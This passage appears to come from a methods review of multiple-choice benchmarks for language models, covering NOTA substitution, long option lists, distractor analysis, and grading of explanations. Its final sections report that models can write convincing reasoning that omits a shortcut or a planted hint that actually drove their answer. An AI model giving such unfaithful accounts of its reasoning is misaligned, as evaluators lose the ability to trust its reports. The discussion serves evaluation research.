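|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, the model has little more than a question such as "What is the diagnosis?", so it should score about 20%, the level of blind guessing. It scored 37.7% with the original options, so they must have helped, perhaps because they suggested what the image showed or because the model had memorised the set. Once the options come from five unrelated questions, nothing marks one of them as the key. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when they swapped distractors in items without stems, and neither result shows whether the model inferred the answer or remembered it.

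The fall to 20% also supports the clinicians' choice of items. If the stems had mentioned a rash, for example, a model could have ruled out heart conditions taken from other questions, and accuracy without the image would have risen.

With the image, accuracy rises because the new distractors are much easier to reject. A model that can tell only that a picture shows a skin disease will miss many questions that list five skin diseases, but it will do well if the other four options are a fracture, a parasite, a heart defect and an eye infection. So the 90.9% isn't a better estimate of diagnostic skill than the 66.3%. It does show that GPT-5 gets useful information from the image, since it scored at chance on the same kind of options without the image. Adding the image raises accuracy by 71 points with irrelevant distractors, but by only 29 with the original ones.

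With 175 items, the standard error of each score is between two and four points. If we treat the runs as independent, the fall from 37.7% to 20.0% is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, and the rise from 66.3% to 90.9% is nearly six times. Most of the single steps in the table are too small to interpret, and some of the percentages, such as 24.3%, don't match any whole number of right answers out of 175. The overall pattern is more convincing because Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also showed it. GPT-4o differed without the image, scoring 3.4% even with the original options, because it often refused to answer.

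#### "Unknown" as an option

In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced one distractor with "Unknown". Without the image, that is arguably the most honest answer, but the scorer counts it as wrong. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 45.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that models treat "Unknown" as a weak distractor rather than a way to abstain.

The arithmetic fits this explanation, since a guesser who ignores one of five options picks the correct answer 25% of the time instead of 20%, a gain of five points. But o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%, so the effect wasn't universal. The prompt also told models to reply only with an option, which may have discouraged them from choosing one that sounds like a refusal.

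#### Change the image and keep the options

In some tests, the model should change its answer. Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that made a distractor correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

The models may have learned to connect these questions with their old answers, but the new images may also be harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The models' wrong choices would help distinguish these explanations. A model that relies on memory should keep choosing the old answer, whereas one that can't interpret the new image should spread its errors over several options.

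### Replace the key with NOTA

Replacing the key tests whether the model can reject all the remaining options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the key of each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that NOTA was now correct for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in both forms, reasoning step by step:

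| Model | Right, original | Right, NOTA version | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Unclear | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Unclear | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Unclear | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

The rows for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are unclear because the article's text and table assign the three losses to different models.

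The confidence intervals are also doubtful, because their endpoints are all multiples of 1/74 instead of 1/68, as if they came from a slightly larger set of questions. This doesn't change the conclusion for the large losses, but DeepSeek-R1's loss is borderline. An exact paired test gives p = 0.03 if the model lost six items and gained none, but p = 0.07 if it lost seven and gained one.

The two versions don't require quite the same reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that reasons should therefore do equally well on both. In the original, the model has to find the best of four options, while in the altered version it has to be confident that three options are all wrong. A doctor who knows the best treatment, but isn't sure whether another on the list would also be acceptable, could get the original right and the altered version wrong.

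#### The same test on newer models

The models in that study are now old, but studies published in 2026 also found large drops. Of the alterations that Cocchieri and colleagues tried, NOTA caused the largest drop for other models as well as GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 89% to 55% and GPT-OSS-120B from about 87% to 64%. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, fell from about 65% to 6%, even though its prompt included an instruction to choose NOTA if no other option was correct.

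Lasik and colleagues report that their best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost about 28 points on English exams and 31 on Polish ones. Those averages mix NOTA with formats in which the model must list every true statement or every correct answer. With five statements there are 31 possible lists, so lucky guesses almost disappear and scores would fall for that reason alone. The results for NOTA by itself are more useful. These come from the LEK, the final exam for Polish medical graduates, which has five options per question:

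| Model | Polish, original | Polish, NOTA | English, original | English, NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 52.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 85.8% | 48.1% | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.4% | 12.6% | 82.6% | 14.1% |
| MediPhi | 33.5% | 61.0% | 63.5% | 20.1% |

Llama-3.3-70B got 14% of the English NOTA questions right in the study by Lasik and colleagues but 43% in the study by Bedi and colleagues. Bedi and colleagues let it reason before answering, whereas Lasik and colleagues made it answer immediately with a letter. The questions also differ. Lasik and colleagues selected theirs with text patterns instead of having a clinician check each one. They also moved questions that made sense without options into a separate test, so questions that depend on the listed options are probably overrepresented in their NOTA set.

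Neither study measures the effect on the strongest models of late 2026. Lasik and colleagues didn't test any flagship commercial models, and Cocchieri and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with low reasoning effort.

#### Reluctance to choose NOTA

A model may know that the other answers are wrong and still avoid "none of the above" (NOTA). Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) point out in *None of the Others* that exams often include this option but seldom make it the correct one, so a model could learn from past exams to avoid it.

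Researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above" (NOTA) in MMLU questions and in a Spanish university entrance exam, and the results suggest that many models had relied on recognizing the answer. On the English MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and o3-mini from 89% to 65%. A model that knew nothing and had no preference among the options would choose NOTA about a quarter of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% suggests that it was avoiding that option.

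Sánchez Salido and colleagues give a different explanation. They propose using the test to separate reasoning from memorisation, because a model can't have memorised NOTA as the answer to these questions. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the entrance exam. They see the larger loss on MMLU as a sign of contamination.

But the entrance exam had never been public, so memory of its questions can hardly explain why models lost half their accuracy on it. Such memory might explain at most the extra seven percentage points lost on MMLU, and that gap could also reflect differences in subject and difficulty between the two exams. Sánchez Salido and colleagues use "memorisation" more broadly, to include recalling familiar associations, and the results are compatible with that. Still, a model that remembers the original answer could notice that it is missing, which would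 help it choose NOTA.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found more direct evidence of reluctance by changing the wording of the "none of the above" option. GPT-4o mini correctly chose the option 37.6% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it was worded to say that none of the options were correct. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate ranged from 13.4% to 32.3% depending on the wording. The models' knowledge of the subject was the same in every version.

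Students, like language models, score lower when NOTA is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8%.

A model can also favor NOTA. MediPhi, another small medical model, nearly doubled its score on the Polish LEK when NOTA replaced the key. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to a habit of choosing NOTA, which the model didn't show in English. When NOTA is the right answer to every question, a model that always chose it would score 100% without understanding the questions.

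#### Items with a second-best answer

NOTA may also not be the correct answer even after the original one is removed. Without "arid and parched", a model could reasonably choose "dry and grass covered" for the desert item, since deserts are dry and some have grass. Exams often ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one, so the next best option becomes the answer when the best is removed.

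Tam and colleagues give an example from MMLU that asks for the name of an unborn animal with the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and the distractors are "a zygote", "a blastocyst" and "an embryo". When "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before.

Estimates of how many items have this problem vary widely. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used text patterns to find questions that already had an option like NOTA, and removed 5% of MMLU. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, trained a classifier to find questions with a second-best answer, and left about 20% of MMLU unaltered. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the questions, and it rejected 27% in science and mathematics and about half in the social sciences. (They report 72.4% agreement with human judgments and a κ of 0.82, but at least one of these figures must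 be wrong, because κ can't be higher than the raw agreement.) In the medical questions of Bedi and colleagues, the clinician did not confirm NOTA for 32 of 100.

If the stricter filters are closer to the truth, many of the "errors" in the study by Sánchez Salido and colleagues may be defensible answers. The differences between subjects fit that explanation. When Tam and colleagues replaced the correct options, accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and detect that it is missing. In business ethics, it has to compare the options, and one of the remaining ones may look good enough.

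#### Make NOTA wrong most of the time

Elhady and colleagues use a design that controls for a general habit of choosing or avoiding NOTA:

1. Set aside the items that have a second-best answer. Elhady and colleagues keep these in the benchmark unaltered, which preserves its size but dilutes the effect.
2. In every other item, pick one of the k options at random and replace it with NOTA. This removes the key from about 1/k of the items and a distractor from the rest.
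3. Record how often the model chooses NOTA when it is correct and how often it does so when another option is correct.

As in the NOTA arm of Raman and colleagues' study, a model that always chooses NOTA scores no better than chance. With four options, a model that never chooses NOTA can't score above 75%.

This design changes the size of the drop considerably. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models with NOTA as the key and, separately, with NOTA in place of a distractor. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% with NOTA as the key and 67.4% with NOTA as a distractor. If NOTA were correct in a quarter of the questions, these models would score

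0.25 × 35.0 + 0.75 × 67.4 = 59.3%,

a drop of 14.5 points. Making NOTA the answer to every question produces a drop of 38.8 points from the same models.

The mixture also helps to interpret the effects of training. Tam and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on questions without a NOTA option, and another on questions that also included NOTA as the key and as a distractor:

| Test | Trained without NOTA | Trained with NOTA |
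|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| NOTA as the key | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| NOTA as a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% |
| Mixture, NOTA correct in a quarter | 55.2% | 55.5% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The copy trained with NOTA scored twice as high when NOTA was the key but worse when NOTA was a distractor, so the two copies' mixed scores are almost the same. Training with NOTA seems mainly to have made the model more likely to choose it. An evaluator who tested only with NOTA as the key might have concluded that the copy trained with it was much better at reasoning.

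When Elhady and colleagues replaced one option in each altered item with NOTA, the average accuracy of the 18 models they tested with immediate answers fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Some rankings changed a lot. Qwen2.5-7B trailed the much larger Llama-3.1-70B by two points on the original benchmarks and by 12 on the altered ones.

In a separate comparison, the average drop was almost the same with step-by-step reasoning (5.2 points) as without it (5.6), but the drop varied widely between models. With reasoning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points, while the version trained to follow instructions lost only 1.7. The two versions share most of their training, so they probably know much the same facts. The gap therefore suggests that the test partly measures how well a model handles an unusual instruction.

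A randomised design still doesn't isolate understanding. Tam and colleagues found that questions with "none of the above" (NOTA) as the key separated strong models from weak ones better than the originals did, but strong models may also be more willing to reject a whole list. Asking the same questions without options helps. If a model writes "arid and parched" unaided and then chooses "dry and grass covered" instead of NOTA, it knew the answer but failed to select the right option. If it fails both the NOTA version and the version without options, its correct choice on the original question may have depended on seeing the key.

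### Lengthen the list

Adding options makes lucky guesses rarer and elimination harder. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave five models lists of 4 to 100 Korean sentences and asked which one contained a spelling or spacing error. They used 30 sentences with errors and tested each 1,000 times at every list length, with new distractors and a new order each time. Each distractor had to pass three spell checkers.

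They ran the test with easy distractors, which were mostly short and simple sentences, and with distractors of all difficulties:

| Model | 4 options, all difficulties | 100 options, all difficulties | 100 options, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 98.1% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 95.1% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 80.0% |
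| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 71.4% |

Lee and Son conclude that high scores on short option lists can overstate competence. They measure this with a "bubble index". To calculate it, they correct a model's scores for chance, divide the score with 100 options by the score with four, and subtract the result from one. An index of 0 means the corrected score doesn't drop with 100 options, and 1 means it drops to chance.

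But some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even if the model's skill stays the same. Suppose a model compares the faulty sentence with each correct one and gets each comparison right 99.6% of the time, independently of the others. With four options it must get three comparisons right, which happens 0.996³ = 98.8% of the time. With 100 options it must get 99 right, which happens only 0.996⁹⁹ = 67% of the time. Its bubble index would be 0.32, even though almost none of its short-list score came from luck.

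Gemini 3 Pro starts from the same 98.8% but falls only to 85.7%, which gives it an index of 0.13. The other four models also do better on long lists than this calculation predicts from their short-list scores. Some errors are probably obvious in any list and others are hard to spot even in a short one, so the comparisons aren't independent. HyperCLOVAX-Think and EXAONE-4.0-32B still lose far more than the rest.

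#### List length or close rivals

A list of 100 sentences also makes the prompt long, which can itself cause errors. To test this, Lee and Son added irrelevant text before or after the question, such as unrelated Korean prose, English translations or strings of symbols, bringing the prompts to roughly 2,000–5,000 tokens. For the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, accuracy with 100 options varied by less than 14 points across the eight kinds of padding. Lee and Son conclude that the main difficulty is ranking many similar candidates rather than reading a long prompt.

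A.X-4.0 found the error in a list of 100 sentences 95.1% of the time when the distractors were easy, but only 56.6% of the time when they were of all difficulties. Both lists were the same length, so the difference comes mostly from the distractors. HyperCLOVAX-Think is an exception to the padding result. Its accuracy on easy lists varied by 47 points with the type of padding and fell most with English text, so the prompt itself contributed to its errors.

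Position mattered again on the long lists. HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first 20 sentences 71% of the time and EXAONE-4.0-32B 64% of the time, although only about a fifth of the errors were in those sentences. Gemini 3 Pro's choices were spread much more evenly. When a model favors the start of the list, its wrong choices are poor evidence of which distractors are convincing.

The 1,000 trials per sentence make the averages look more precise than they are. Repeating the trials reduces the noise from the choice and order of distractors, but there are still only 30 errors to find. For A.X-4.0's average of 56.6%, the standard error from the choice of those 30 errors could be as high as nine percentage points.

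Long lists are also hard to build for most exams. In a spelling test, any correct sentence can be a distractor for any faulty one, but a question about a diagnosis has far fewer plausible wrong answers. When language models extended MMLU-Pro's lists to ten options, some of the distractors they produced were implausible or even correct.

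## Read wrong choices and explanations as evidence of reasoning

Some test writers match each distractor to a common student mistake, so that a student who picks it shows the teacher what to correct. *DiVERT* (2024), which describes a system for writing math distractors, explains that a good set of distractors may be enough to measure overall ability, but a teacher also needs to know the error behind each one. If the same approach worked for language models, a wrong choice would show where the model's reasoning failed.

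### A physics item with a mistake behind each distractor

Physics teachers have a well-studied test of this kind, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE). It has 47 items with five to nine options each, and it tests whether students think about force as Newton did. Researchers have interviewed students about their reasoning and matched many of the wrong options to named misconceptions. They avoid publishing the answer key, so here is an invented item on a similar topic:

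| Part | Text | What someone who picks it may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | You throw a ball straight up. Ignore air resistance. Which option best describes the total force on the ball after it leaves your hand, while it is still rising? | |
| Distractor | A. upward, getting weaker | A moving object needs a force in its direction of motion, and the throw supplies one that runs out |
| Key | B. downward and constant | Gravity is the only force on the ball |
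| Distractor | C. downward, getting weaker | A slower object has less force on it |
| Distractor | D. zero until the ball starts to fall | Gravity acts only on falling objects |

A single choice of A could be a guess. But a student who holds the belief behind it should also choose predictable answers to other questions, such as zero force at the top of the throw and a growing downward force on the way down. If each of three such questions has four options, a blind guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of giving all three predicted answers. The FMCE has sets of three linked items that follow an object as it changes direction, so a teacher can look for this pattern.

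### Tell a shared mistake from scattered guesses

Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure how widely a class's wrong answers spread over the distractors. If p_i is the share of the wrong answers that went to distractor i, the entropy of the wrong answers is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

and 2^H is the effective number of distractors in use. It equals 1 if everyone who is wrong picks the same option. If the wrong answers spread evenly, it equals the full number of distractors. Dividing it by the full number gives the degree of randomness, which lets an analyst compare items with different numbers of options.

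Four of their made-up examples, each with four distractors, show how the measure behaves:

| Wrong answers per distractor | Effective number | Degree of randomness | Share of the most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 2.21 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 100% |

The second row counts as slightly more random than the third, even though 10 of 13 students in the second row chose the same wrong answer, while two wrong answers are equally popular in the third. Diener and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To find a single dominant error, they recommend an older measure that gives more weight to the largest group. The share of the most popular distractor serves much the same purpose and is easier to explain.

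The researchers applied the method to two physics classes at a university in Botswana, with 48 and 206 students. Median scores were very low, at 19% and 15%. On seven items, no more than about 20% of students were right and the degree of randomness was 0.40 or less. About 80% of the wrong answers to these items matched the misconception that earlier interviews had linked to each item. (The article also gives 89% and 88% for the two classes, but its item-by-item figures average 81% and 78%.) A student choosing blindly among four to eight distractors would pick any particular one only 13–25% of the time.

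The researchers had picked items on which wrong answers clustered, so some distractor had to be popular. The result is convincing because the popular distractor was usually the one the interviews had predicted. But on another item, the documented misconception matched only 14% of the wrong answers in one class and 2% in the other, and Diener and colleagues suggest that these students were making a different mistake.

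They also split each class at its median score. Among students who got an item wrong, those in the upper half chose the documented misconception more often than those in the lower half in 13 of 14 comparisons. Diener and colleagues think this suggests a coherent but mistaken theory, since a merely attractive distractor should have drawn the weaker students at least as much. However, a wrong answer key could produce the same pattern.

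#### Group the distractors by mistake

A widely shared misconception can look like guessing if it leads to several different options. In the smaller class, items 27 and 28 of the FMCE, which belong to the same linked set, had degrees of randomness of 0.71 and 0.23, even though the same misconception accounted for 75% of the wrong answers to item 27 and 88% of those to item 28. The degrees of randomness alone would suggest scattered guesses on item 27 and a shared error on item 28. Diener and colleagues attribute differences like this mainly to the number of options that express the misconception. An analyst who knows which distractors express the same misconception should add up their counts before calculating the entropy.

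#### Allow for small numbers of errors

Diener and colleagues describe their method as independent of sample size. The formula is, but the estimates aren't. Suppose three examinees miss an item with three distractors and all of them guess blindly. They all choose the same distractor in 1/9 of cases, split two to one in 6/9 and choose three different ones in 2/9. The average effective number is

(1/9) × 1 + (6/9) × 1.89 + (2/9) × 3 = 2.04,

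although the true value for blind guessing is 3. The real data may contain some of this bias, since all seven items had a lower degree of randomness in the class of 48 than in the class of 206.

A panel of strong models may make only three errors on an item, so the bias matters. The simplest remedy is to simulate the same number of random errors many times and see how often they cluster as much as the real ones do. This comparison will still overstate the evidence if most of the errors come from related models.

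A preference for one answer letter can also look like random guessing. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, has three types of distractor. In Arabic, 34.4% of the models' errors were the closest near-matches and 26.9% were the least related options. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, showed no preference among the types, as a random guesser would, but it picked option D in 89.6% of cases.

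### Students' misconceptions and models' errors

An evaluator who uses a test like the FMCE on models has to know whether the distractors that mislead students also mislead models. The evidence suggests that they only sometimes do.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 downloadable models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 549 reading, history and economics items from a US national assessment and 504 reading items for learners of English. For each item, they took each model's probabilities for the four answer letters, averaged them over four rotations of the options, and compared the averages with the share of students who had chosen each option.

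Large models' probabilities were much more concentrated on a single answer than students' choices are. Säuberli and colleagues therefore flattened each model's probabilities by the amount that brought them closest to the students' answers. They chose that amount using the same data they used for the comparison, so the results are a best case for the models.

They then compared the models with a baseline that gave the key the same probability on every item and divided the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models clearly beat this baseline, and only on the easiest of the English-learner tests. In one example, students often chose a particular distractor, but Qwen2.5-0.5B gave it almost no probability. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that models are bad at predicting which wrong options will mislead people.

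The comparison with the baseline is a harsh test of that claim, because the score also depends on the key. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Here are three predictions for an invented item:

| | Key | A | C | D | Divergence from students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' choices | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Distractors treated alike | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.15 |
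| Wrong distractor most popular | 50% | 5% | 10% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Distractors in proportion, key too high | 80% | 14% | 4% | 2% | 0.22 |

The last prediction has the distractors in exactly the right proportions but still scores worse than the baseline because it overestimates how many students get the item right. The models in the study had this problem too. Even after the adjustment, their confidence in the key correlated only loosely with difficulty for students (0.32 to 0.56 on the test where they did best). Misjudging difficulty may therefore be part of why they failed to beat the baseline.

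#### Compare only the wrong answers

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* avoids this problem by also looking at the items that a model gets wrong. It covers 3,202 items with data on student choices. When models were wrong, they picked the students' most popular distractor 49–59% of the time if the researchers read the choice from the option letters, and 39–44% of the time if the researchers scored the text of each option.

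With three distractors, random errors would match a third of the time. After a correction for chance like the one for guessing, the letter-based figures are 24–38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the text-based figures are only 9–16%. So models' errors resemble students' errors, but knowing that a distractor misleads students is a poor guide to what a particular model will choose.

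Having models role-play students doesn't seem to help much in predicting which wrong answers real students choose. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated school students of different skill levels answering mathematics questions. The simulated classes predicted which questions real students would find hard, with correlations as high as 0.82. But their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31–47% of the items.

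Models can describe misconceptions more reliably than they share them. When asked to write distractors for a mathematics problem, they usually solve it correctly first, then describe a mistake a student might make, work out the wrong answer it leads to, and choose among the candidates. Teachers learn to write distractors in much the same way. Doing this well shows that a model knows about a misconception, but not that it has the misconception itself.

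#### Distractors that mislead models

Who wrote a distractor may affect how often models choose it. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning in early childhood, includes questions with one distractor written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. The expert's distractor drew only 22.1% of wrong answers, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had been spread evenly. The share was similar for Qwen models (21.0%) and others (22.9%), so the generated distractors didn't mislead only Qwen models. However, some of the generated distractors might be partly correct, which would also attract models.

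People can do better at judging which distractors will be hard for models. For *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, question designers marked the distractors they considered strongest. Models gave these a higher probability than the true answer about two-thirds of the time. However, language models generated most of the marked distractors, so the designers were mostly recognising strong distractors rather than writing them.

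A distractor meant to be tempting may also draw no more errors than the other wrong options. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, designates one of the three wrong options in each puzzle as the intended trap. On the two types of puzzle tested for this, models' errors weren't significantly concentrated on the trap. Neither were people's errors on the mental rotation puzzles (p = 0.07), so the result is better evidence about the traps than about a difference between people and models.

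An evaluator who wants diagnostic distractors for models should build them from mistakes models make. The evaluator should give a varied panel of models the questions without options, sort the wrong answers by the error that led to them, and turn the common errors into distractors. The evaluator should then test the finished items on models that weren't in the panel.

### The chosen option and the error behind it

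Even a distractor based on a real mistake can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Raman and colleagues tested models with and without options, and report that a model's wrong choice is often misleading evidence of the mistake it made. They also found that harder distractors don't reliably stop models from exploiting the options, so writing better distractors may not solve either problem.

A short calculation shows how the diagnosis can go wrong. A ball falls from rest for 3 seconds, with gravity at 10 m/s², and the question is how far it falls. The formula is half of gravity times the time squared, so the answer is ½ × 10 × 3² = 45 metres. These are plausible distractors:

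| Distractor | Calculation | Intended mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | ½ × 10 × 3 | Forgets to square the time |
| 30 m | 10 × 3 | Calculates the final speed instead of the distance |
| 90 m | 10 × 3² | Forgets the half |

Suppose a model uses the right formula but calculates 3² as 6. It gets ½ × 10 × 6 = 30 and picks 30 m. The model made an arithmetic error, but anyone relying on the teacher's notes would conclude that it confused speed with distance.

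Or suppose the model misreads the time as 4 seconds and gets 80 metres. That isn't on the list, so it picks the nearest option, 90 metres, and appears to have forgotten the factor of one half. Raman and colleagues' work on free answers showed that some models often pick the nearest option. A model that guesses when its answer isn't listed may pick any of the three.

Many of the distractors in Raman and colleagues' study were models' own wrong answers, which nobody had designed to identify misconceptions. A carefully built test like the FMCE might identify them better, but there is a similar worry about school tests. In *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, Birenbaum and Tatsuoka gave 285 eighth-grade students a test on adding fractions; 148 wrote their own answers and 137 chose from options. They compared the types of error and the misconceptions each version revealed, and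 concluded that the format affects the diagnosis.

Evaluators can check their own distractors in four steps:

1. Give the model each question without options and keep its working.
2. Have a subject expert name the error in each wrong answer, without seeing which distractor the model chose later.
3. Ask the question again with options, in a new conversation.
4. For items that the model missed both times, count how often the error in its working is the one that the chosen distractor represents.

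If a model's chosen distractor matches its error on the version without options for 14 of 40 items, a count of chosen distractors would have given the wrong diagnosis for the other 26. But a model may also make different mistakes each time it tries a question. Running the version without options twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from this. If the model makes the same error both times on only 20 of the 40 items, the 14 matches should be compared with 20 rather than 40.

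A model's repeated choices also need careful interpretation. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added misleading but irrelevant information to problems and repeated each problem over several rounds. A model without a reasoning mode gave the same wrong answer each time, while a reasoning model's answers varied. Someone looking only at the choices might have concluded that the first model had a firm misconception and the second was guessing, although the same irrelevant information had misled both.

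### Ask for a reason for every option

Since the choice reveals so little about the error, an evaluator can ask the model to explain its choice. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber recommend tests in which models construct and explain their answers, partly because these are closer to how people use models. On a multiple-choice item, the model can explain why the key is right and why each distractor is wrong.

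#### Write the rubric first

The rubric should list what a good reason for each option must contain and which false statements lose the mark. A subject expert should write it before reading any replies, because a fluent explanation can make a weak reason look acceptable.

Sorting the distractors by type of fault helps to make the rubric specific. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), which deals with standardised English tests, uses four types:

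- The option contradicts the text or data.
- It relies on information that the question doesn't give.
- It is partly true but doesn't answer this question.
- It results from a common error in calculation.

Under such a rubric, a model gets no credit for writing "This option is wrong" or "A is wrong because B is right", since it can write the latter about any distractor once it has picked the correct answer. The prompt should ask for reasons that would still make sense without the other options.

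The evaluator then scores the choice and each reason separately. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) has a useful rating scheme, although its reviewers were judging a different task, predicting which of two distractors would confuse more students. They rated an explanation's logic, its factual accuracy and their agreement with its final choice on separate five-point scales. A valid argument from a false premise would score high on logic but low on accuracy, and a single overall score would hide the difference.

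#### A right answer with a false reason

Suppose a model picks B, the key, in the item about the rising ball, and gives these reasons:

| Option | What the rubric requires | The model's reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. upward, getting weaker | Nothing pushes the ball up once it has left the hand | The throw still pushes the ball up, but gravity is stronger | 0 |
| B. downward and constant | Gravity is the only force, and it stays practically the same | The pull of gravity on the ball doesn't change | 1 |
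| C. downward, getting weaker | Without air resistance, the force doesn't depend on speed | Gravity doesn't weaken when the ball slows down | 1 |
| D. zero until the ball starts to fall | Gravity acts throughout the flight | Gravity pulls on the ball on the way up too | 1 |

An ordinary exam, which grades only the choice, would give the model full marks. When its reasons are graded too, the model scores 1 out of 1 for the choice and 3 out of 4 for the explanation. Its reason for rejecting A contains the misconception that A was meant to detect, that a throw leaves a push behind in the ball. That reason also contradicts the model's choice of "constant", because a fading upward push and unchanged gravity would make the total downward force grow.

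The average score for the reasons, 75%, makes this look like a minor slip. Counting only items with four sound reasons can mislead in the other direction. A model whose reasons are each right 95% of the time, independently, would give four sound reasons on only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of items. It is better to report the choice, the average score for the reasons and the false beliefs that recur.

To test whether the false sentence reflects more than careless wording, the evaluator could ask for the ball's acceleration just after it leaves the hand and again just before it reaches the top. Both should be about 9.8 m/s² downward. If a push lingered, the first value would be smaller. A model that gives 9.8 both times can apply the correct physics here, even if its explanation was poor.

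#### Change one fact in the stem

The next step is to change the item so that a distractor becomes correct. Here, changing one fact, from "Ignore air resistance" to "Air resistance is strong", changes the answer from B to C. Air resistance opposes the motion, so it pushes the rising ball downward, together with gravity. As the ball slows, the air resistance shrinks and the total downward force weakens.

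A model that relies on memory should keep choosing B. But a model that understands the original item could also fail the new one, which requires knowing how air resistance depends on speed.

The evaluator also needs changes that don't affect the answer, such as replacing the ball with an orange. Without them, a model could do well just by avoiding the familiar answer whenever a familiar item's wording changes.

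Changed items can also show whether the scores for the reasons are worth having. Imagine that a model picks the key on 80 items, and an evaluator then tries a changed version of each:

| Reasons on the original item | Changed version right | Changed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All sound | 48 | 6 |
| At least one false | 17 | 9 |

The model gets 89% of the changed items right when its original reasons were all sound, and 65% when at least one was false. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so the scores for the reasons seem to predict whether the model gets the changed item right. If the two rates had been equal, the rubric might have been measuring how well the model writes. Items with false reasons may also be harder, so the comparison is best made among items of similar difficulty.

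### Explanations composed after the choice

All of this scoring assesses the content of an explanation. It is harder to establish whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer, which researchers call faithfulness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), an article from the German machine-learning centre MCML, warns that models can write convincing reasoning while relying on a shortcut. It compares this to a student who already knows the answer and works backwards to a neat solution.

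Checking that an explanation is coherent doesn't rule this out. In Akimitsu's experiment, the misleading information made models answer incorrectly more often, but they still explained their answers, and the answers still followed from those explanations. One model rated a problem as easier when it contained the misleading information. Gu and colleagues altered the options in medical image questions and also found that leading models produced convincing but flawed reasoning.

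A model's explanation isn't necessarily made up after the choice. Balepur and colleagues ran faithfulness tests on reasoning traces in which models worked from the options alone, and the traces passed. Whether an explanation reflects how the model chose may depend on the model, the item and the way the evaluator asks. An explanation can have produced the choice only if the model wrote it before choosing.

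#### Plant a hint

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt, such as a note that an expert prefers option C. The evaluator then counts how often the model's explanation mentions the hint on items where the model switches to C. If the explanation for a physics question cites only the physics, it has left out something that affected the choice.

Some models would have switched anyway, since their answers vary between runs. The evaluator should rerun the original prompt without a hint and subtract the switches to C that occur by chance.

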